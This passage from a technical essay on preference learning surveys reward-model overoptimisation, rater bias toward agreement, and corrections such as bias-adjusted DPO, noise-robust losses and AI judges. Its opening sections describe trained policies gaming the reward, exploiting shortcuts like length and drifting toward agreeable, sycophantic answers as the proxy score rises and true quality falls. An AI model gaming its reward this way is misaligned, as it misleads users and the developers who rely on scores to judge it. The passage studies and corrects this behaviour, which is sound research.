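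The gold score rose and then fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The gain in gold score followed d(a − b × d) for best-of-N and d(a − b × log d) for reinforcement learning, where a and b depend on the reward model. The best-of-N gain therefore peaks at d = a/(2b) and falls to zero at d = a/b. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000 and then correctly predicted results up to N = 60,000, which makes the formula more convincing than one that was only fitted to existing data.

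They suggest two main causes. The first is that high scores are partly luck, so picking the highest scores partly picks errors. If the errors vary as much as true quality does, only half of any rise in the score is real. But if the errors are normally distributed, this effect alone never lowers quality. The fall in quality probably comes from the second cause, which is that the policy moves to text unlike anything in the training comparisons, where a shortcut such as scoring by length may no longer work.

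Larger reward models and more comparisons both reduced the problem. In these experiments, the KL penalty worked like stopping training early and did not improve the gold score at a given distance from the starting policy, though Gao and colleagues warn that this could depend on their settings.

Direct methods also overoptimise, even though they leave out the reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgments as the standard and found that the formula Gao and colleagues had used for reinforcement learning also fitted direct methods well. Correcting for length changed the results but didn't prevent overoptimisation, and may have made it worse.

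More recently, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far a developer can safely optimise with a given amount of data. In their theory, the largest possible gain grows roughly like

√( min(log M, K) )

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence the developer allows. Once K passes roughly log M, further optimisation has nothing left to gain and risks overoptimisation. They tested the dependence on M with between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Over that range, log M only doubles, from 6.4 to 12.6, so 500 times as much data supports about twice the divergence and about 40% more gain. The formula fitted the peak gains closely, but so did a version without the square root, so the exact shape is less certain than the slow growth.

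All these experiments used a reward model or GPT-4 in place of people. Gao and colleagues name this as their main limitation, because it leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want. Averaging several reward models, a common remedy, does not correct such a mismatch. It cancels errors that differ between the models, but not a bias they share, such as a preference for agreement if they all learned from raters who favour it.

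In the running example, the correct answer is better by 0.5, but the raters' choices put the agreeable one ahead by 0.30. Training with β at 0.1 moves the policy from 30% agreement to 90%, which raises the average score by 0.18 but lowers the average value by 0.30. If the same raters made new comparisons, they would favour the trained policy over the original.

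## Separating bias from value

Since more choices from the same raters can't expose a bias they all share, a correction needs information from somewhere else.

### One sum, many ways to split it

In the running example, the agreeable answer's value is 0.5 lower than the correct answer's, but raters add 0.8 for agreement, which gives it a fitted lead of 0.30. Other pairs of numbers would give the same lead. The table shows four of them. For each pair, it lists the share of agreeing responses a developer would get by training on the value alone, starting from 30% with β at 0.1.

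| Value of agreeing, relative to correcting | Raters' bias towards agreeing | Agreement after training |
|---|---|---|
| +0.8 | −0.5 | 99.9% |
| +0.3 | 0 | 90% |
| 0 | 0.3 | 30% |
| −0.5 | 0.8 | 0.3% |

All four rows predict that the agreeable answer wins 57.4% of the time, so no number of comparisons can distinguish them. Ordinary preference training assumes the second row, but in this example the fourth is correct.

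Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove a more general result in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They split a person into a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and contains all of the person's biases. Even if an observer knows what the person would do in every situation, that behaviour is compatible with any reward function, because some planner would produce it from that reward function. The proof takes one line, since a planner can ignore the reward function and simply output the behaviour.

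Their poker example is less artificial. Alice holds a strong hand, Bob is playing very confidently, and Alice calls. She may want his money and infer from her cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and infer from his confidence that he will. These opposite goals lead to the same call. Watching Alice play a hand when she knows Bob's cards would help us tell which goal she has, but only if we assume she is trying to get what she wants.

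### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

When many theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann ask whether the same preference could separate bias from value. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function together.

Some absurd explanations of a rater's choices are very short. One is that the rater wants nothing and clicks according to a fixed rule. Another is that the rater wants only to click whatever they do click, and always succeeds. A program for either needs little more than a description of the rater's behaviour. In a talk about the result, Armstrong says that the simplest explanations of human behaviour tend to be ones like "humans are fully rational", under which every decision anyone has made was the best possible one.

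The behavior of a person who pursues some goals imperfectly could also be explained by the opposite goals and a tendency to choose backwards, since both explanations predict exactly the same choices. Reversing both parts barely lengthens the program. A standard simplicity rule halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit, so if the reversal added three bits, the reversed explanation would still be an eighth as probable as the original, and an assistant that acted on it would pursue whatever the person least wanted.

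Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that the sensible explanation is much longer than the absurd ones, and this is the weakest step in the argument. They argue that a sensible explanation must include many details about bias, such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They add that cultures disagree about what counts as rational, and that nobody has found a simple way to separate goals from biases.

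But human behaviour is complicated, and the sensible explanation could still be the shortest way to generate it. A similar argument would seem to show that simplicity can't identify the laws of physics, since a theory could put the whole history of the universe in its starting conditions and have laws that do nothing. This objection weakens the conjecture, but it doesn't affect the first theorem, which doesn't rely on simplicity. It also does little to rule out the reversed explanation.

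### Assumptions that break the tie

People infer what others want all the time, and their inferences often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", their term for beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour.

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. Most of us would assume that the student wanted to finish and misjudged how long it would take, rather than that the student wanted to lose sleep and then miss the deadline.

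Shah and colleagues tested how few assumptions a program needs to separate bias from value. They first assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks, but this isn't enough, because the reversed explanation also fits every task. They then also assumed either that the person is close to optimal or that the developer knows what the person wants in some of the tasks. In the second case, the program learns the person's bias from the tasks with known goals and accounts for it when inferring the person's goals in the others.

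Results from simulated people moving around a grid were mixed. Learning the bias could work better than assuming the wrong one. But a neural network that imitates planning is less accurate than an exact planning formula, and this loss of accuracy outweighed the gain from learning the bias. Shah and colleagues recommend a compromise that combines data with what psychologists already know about human biases.

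For preference data, the tasks with known goals would be questions with checkable answers. If raters' choices on those questions show a bias of 0.8 towards agreement, the developer can subtract 0.8 on questions whose answers nobody can check. This assumes that the bias is the same size on both kinds of question. Shah and colleagues concede that people probably have different biases in different tasks. For example, a rater who isn't swayed by flattery about their arithmetic may still be swayed by flattery about their poetry.

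### How wrong can the model of the rater be?

Any model of raters' bias will be partly wrong. A small error does little harm. If the developer in the running example assumes a bias of 0.7 instead of 0.8, the correct answer's estimated lead is 0.4 instead of 0.5. But if the developer assumes a bias of 0.2, the agreeable answer still comes out ahead.

Small errors about behaviour can also produce large errors about value, especially when people nearly always prefer one answer. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan showed in 2022 that tiny, maliciously chosen biases can make the inferred reward arbitrarily wrong. Under reasonable conditions, however, they found that the error in the reward grows only in proportion to the error in the model of the person.

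The kind of error matters as well as its size. Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate showed that the usual noisy-choice model is robust to many mistakes about how noisy people are, provided they still take the best action most often, but not to a mistake about how much they discount the future. The condition about the best action resembles the weak form of the unbiased-choice assumption, so their result doesn't help a developer whose raters usually pick the agreeable answer.

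An irrational person can be easier to learn from than a rational one if the developer knows how they are irrational. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) illustrates this with two simulated drivers. The rational driver plans so far ahead that they drive the same way whether or not they care about speed. The short-sighted driver starts to overtake on the right if they want to go fast, and merges and stays in lane if they don't, so the developer can tell from their behaviour what they want.

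Chan and colleagues simulated eight kinds of irrationality in 20 small random environments, with 64 possible reward functions in each. For every kind except a form of loss aversion, at least one degree of irrationality made the reward easier to infer than perfect rationality did. The researchers gave the program an exact model of each simulated person's irrationality, so the result doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem.

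When the program treated a systematically biased person as merely noisy, its conclusions could be worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its initial guess. Modelling the right kind of bias without knowing its exact strength was still better than assuming noise. The researchers simulated the people because a test on real people would require knowing what they truly wanted, and finding that out is the original problem.

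### Declaring a feature irrelevant

The most direct correction is for the developer to name a feature, such as length, and declare that it should not count as quality. R-DPO, a version of DPO that corrects for length, adds this to the score gap in DPO's loss:

α × (length of chosen answer − length of rejected answer)

The developer has to choose α. If it is 0.005, an extra 100 tokens adds 0.5 to the log-odds that the longer answer is preferred. The policy is trained to fit only the remaining log-odds, so it learns less when the longer answer wins and more when the shorter one does.

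Bias-adjusted DPO estimates the size of the bias from the choices and works for any feature a program can detect. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, give each annotator k a number θ_k, the bonus that annotator gives to answers with the feature. The loss is

−log σ( DPO's implied score gap + θ_k × (feature in chosen − feature in rejected) )

where the feature counts as 1 if the answer has it and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose θ is 0.8 and the policy has no view yet about two answers, one long and one short. The formula gives the long answer a 69% chance. If it wins, the update has a strength of 0.31, compared with 0.5 in ordinary DPO. If the short answer wins, the strength is 0.69. A win against the bias therefore counts for more than twice as much as a win in line with it.

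### Which comparisons reveal quality?

The θ term is zero when both answers have the feature or neither does, so the choice depends only on quality. When only one answer has it, the choice depends on both quality and bias. The method uses the first kind of comparison to isolate quality and the second to identify bias.

Comparing answers only with others of similar length shows which long answers are better and which short answers are better, but not how a good short answer compares with a good long one. A network might learn to recognise accurate facts in both groups and so score both on one scale, but the choices don't guarantee this.

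Ferrara and colleagues prove that, with enough overlap between annotators, unlimited choices determine every difference between the annotators' biases but not the average bias. Suppose two annotators judge the same pair, and their log-odds of choosing the long answer are 0.3 and 0.9. Their biases must differ by 0.6, but they could be 0.3 and 0.9 if length has no value, or 0 and 0.6 if length is worth 0.3. The average is what matters for the policy, because the policy isn't told which annotator will judge its answer.

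So the method needs a further assumption, which Ferrara and colleagues call an anchor. By default, they treat the reference policy's rate of using the feature as correct. In the running example, agreement would stay at 30%, as in the third row of the first table. Like the agreement penalty of Shapira and colleagues, this prevents the rise to 90%, but it doesn't recover the fact that agreeing is worse. Ferrara and colleagues say that choosing the anchor is a normative decision that can't be made from the labels.

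The default anchor comes from the order in which the bias numbers and the policy change during training, and isn't written into the loss either. Both start at zero preference for the feature, but the bias numbers change much faster, so they absorb most of the shared preference before the policy can. When Ferrara and colleagues gave each annotator a separate number with no shared average, the numbers changed more slowly. This version could represent the same average bias as a version with one number for everyone, but on real data about length it removed only 17% of the lengthening that DPO caused, compared with 51% for the single number.

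### What bias-adjusted DPO achieves

The first test used 60 simulated annotators, so the researchers knew the true biases. They signed answers from UltraFeedback with first names that readers associate with women or men and with Black or white people. The annotators then voted, and on average favoured names associated with women and with Black people. The second test used MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 real annotators chose between answers. When one answer had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other, the longer one won 73% of the time.

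The table shows the results for models with 0.5 billion and 8 billion parameters, using one bias number per feature for all annotators.

| Measure | Model | Reference policy | DPO | Bias-adjusted DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a woman's name | 0.5B | 50% | 96% | 55% |
| Chance of a woman's name | 8B | 47% | 97% | 49% |
| Chance of a name associated with Black people | 0.5B | 52% | 99% | 61% |
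| Chance of a name associated with Black people | 8B | 52% | 99% | 56% |
| Average length in tokens | 0.5B | 289 | 385 | 341 |
| Average length in tokens | 8B | 310 | 378 | 344 |

The results for names are impressive, but they show only that the method works when its assumptions hold, because the simulated annotators voted by the same formula the method assumes. Names are also an easy case morally, because nobody thinks a signature makes an explanation of photosynthesis better.

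Length bias is harder to separate from value, because longer answers are sometimes better. Ferrara and colleagues therefore checked how well the policy's implied scores predicted annotators' choices on new pairs. In one set of runs with the smaller model, DPO predicted 64% of choices when the answers differed clearly in length and 52% when they didn't. With bias-adjusted DPO, the figures were 53% and 52%. The researchers treat the smaller gap as evidence that the bias has gone, but the gap would also shrink if the method had removed a reasonable preference for fuller answers. Guessing would get 50%, so the corrected scores hardly predicted people's choices, which suggests that this small model had mostly learned from the annotators to prefer longer answers.

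The methods built only for length did worse. R-DPO removed 77% of the extra length in the smaller model and 89% in the larger one, but its implied scores then tended to favour the shorter answer. At its published strength, R-DPO shortened the smaller model's answers to 138 tokens, and they used more markdown than DPO's. SamPO, which compares equal numbers of tokens from each answer, made answers longer than DPO did.

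The policy keeps its preference for any feature that the developer doesn't declare. When Ferrara and colleagues declared only the gender associated with the names, the chance that the policy chose a name associated with Black people stayed at 99%. The method also removed just 28% of the gender shift, because the policy favoured names associated with Black women, so the undeclared racial preference preserved much of the gender preference. A developer can declare length or lists because a program can count them, but agreement with a false belief is much harder to detect. Developers also can't declare a bias that nobody has thought of.

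The developer can replace the default anchor for names with a target, such as using women's names half the time. Ferrara and colleagues trained the biased DPO policy on pairs of its own answers that differed only in the signature, with no human labels, and brought both name probabilities close to 50%. But in one such run, 69% of the signatures the model wrote still had names associated with Black women, because the usual sampling settings favour the few most probable names. Setting a target also requires a fair rate, and there isn't one for length.

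### A known rate of random error

Noise-robust losses use a different piece of outside information, the share ε of labels that are wrong at random. One version, which Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan applied to DPO in 2024, replaces the loss for each comparison with

( (1 − ε) × loss for the recorded label − ε × loss for the opposite label ) / (1 − 2ε)

With ε at 0.2, the corrected loss counts each comparison as one and a third votes for the recorded winner and minus a third of a vote for the loser, so the effects of random flips cancel on average. In the earlier example, where flips cut the correct answer's win rate from 62.2% to 57.3%, this correction raises the score gap from 0.30 back to 0.5.

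The correction can do harm if the errors are not random. Suppose the agreeable answer wins 57.4% of comparisons, and a developer assumes the result is this close because raters err at random 20% of the time. Applying the formula then increases the agreeable answer's lead from 0.30 to about 0.5. Random and systematic errors can produce the same choices, so the developer has to find the source of the error some other way, such as by asking raters questions with obvious answers.

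The formula also worsens overconfidence when each pair has only one label, because the subtracted term makes the loss fall without limit as the score gap grows.

### Extra measurements of the rater

Response times carry information that choices don't. In the drift-diffusion model, which the psychologist Roger Ratcliff introduced in 1978, evidence for each option builds up until it reaches a threshold, so people with strong preferences decide faster. In the simplest version, a person whose preference is g in log-odds takes, on average, tanh(g/2) / (g/2) times as long to decide as an indifferent person, where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent. This ratio is 0.92 when g is 1 and 0.48 when g is 4.

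Decision times could help the college chatbot. Low-income students gain 4 from hearing about the Pell Grant and the others lose 1. Anonymous choices would look the same if everyone lost 0.21, but the decision times would differ. With the two groups of students, people who chose the answer with the grant would take 0.68 units of time on average, and people who chose the other answer would take 0.92. If everyone lost 0.21, the average would be almost exactly 1 for both answers.

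These calculations assume that all raters are equally cautious, and they leave out reading time, which could easily hide the difference when the answers are several paragraphs long. Response times also can't reveal a bias that raters share. A rater who favors the agreeable answer by 0.3 because they like agreement takes as long to choose as one who favors it by 0.3 for a good reason.

Repeating items has the same limitation. Asking raters to judge a pair again can show whether their choices are firm or random, and whether the population is divided or uniform, but a biased rater will usually repeat the bias.

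A developer can measure the bias directly by using expert judgments. Suppose fact-checkers with no preference for agreement judge the same kind of pair and choose the correct answer 62.2% of the time, while ordinary raters choose it 42.6% of the time. The log-odds are 0.5 and −0.3, so the raters' bias is the difference, 0.8. If the developer already has plenty of ordinary choices, they could estimate the bias as between about 0.4 and 1.2 with 100 expert judgments, and between about 0.67 and 0.93 with 1,000.

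Ferrara and colleagues similarly suggest fixing their anchor with a small set of judgments from annotators known to be unbiased, but they haven't tried it. The hard part is knowing who is unbiased, especially on questions with no checkable answer, such as how warm a chatbot should be to a grieving person.

### Principles, rubrics and AI judges

A developer can also replace the person who chooses with a language model. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic researchers described in 2022, the model picks between two answers according to a written principle, such as choosing the less harmful one. A rubric breaks the judgment into separate questions, for example whether the answer corrects the user's mistake and whether it is polite. The developer decides how much each question counts.

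Written standards make some value judgments visible. If a rubric gives accuracy three points and politeness one, users can see those weights and object to them, but they can't see how a crowd worker privately weighs the two. However, a rubric leaves out whatever its writers forgot, and someone still has to apply it. A judge who prefers agreeable replies may decide that a vague one "corrects the mistake" when it doesn't.

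Replacing human raters with an AI judge replaces their biases with the judge's, which can be larger. In the altered pairs of Bharadwaj and colleagues, the AI judge had a stronger bias toward agreement than the human raters did.

The biases may also be harder to average out when all the labels come from one model. People have somewhat different tastes, so some of their leanings cancel across a large group, whereas a single model's leanings affect all of its labels.

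An AI judge can also make the right choice for a bad reason. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares models' written critiques with those of human annotators on the same pairs. In one example, a model and an annotator both prefer the first of two answers about the French Revolution. The annotator prefers it because the second contains historical errors, but the model writes that both are accurate and that the first is better structured.

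Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a flawed critique for 26% of its correct choices, Claude 3.7 Sonnet for 34%, and a 7-billion-parameter model trained as a judge for 44%. In mathematics, correct answers almost never had bad reasoning on the same test. The difference makes sense, because a judge with two options can be right half the time by guessing.

"Flawed" here mostly means that the model's main points didn't match the annotator's, so a model with a good reason that the annotator missed would also be marked as flawed. A language model did the matching, and the researchers checked its accuracy on only 49 examples. The experiments with swapped choices showed that people's own explanations aren't fully reliable either.

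Still, the problem matters for training, because a judge that picks the accurate answer for its layout will pick the inaccurate one when the layouts are reversed. A test that counts only correct choices won't reveal this in advance. Wang and colleagues therefore rewarded their judges for matching the human critique as well as the human choice, and these judges chose more accurately than judges trained on choices alone.

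Human critiques are expensive, so the researchers also trained a second model to predict how closely a critique would match a human one. Using this model worked about as well as having human critiques for all the data. Asking a language model whether a critique was sound worked much worse. On the 49 examples, Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 73% of the time, GPT-5 mini 49% and GPT-4o mini 27%. Comparing the critiques with human ones raised these scores to 92%, 86% and 73%.
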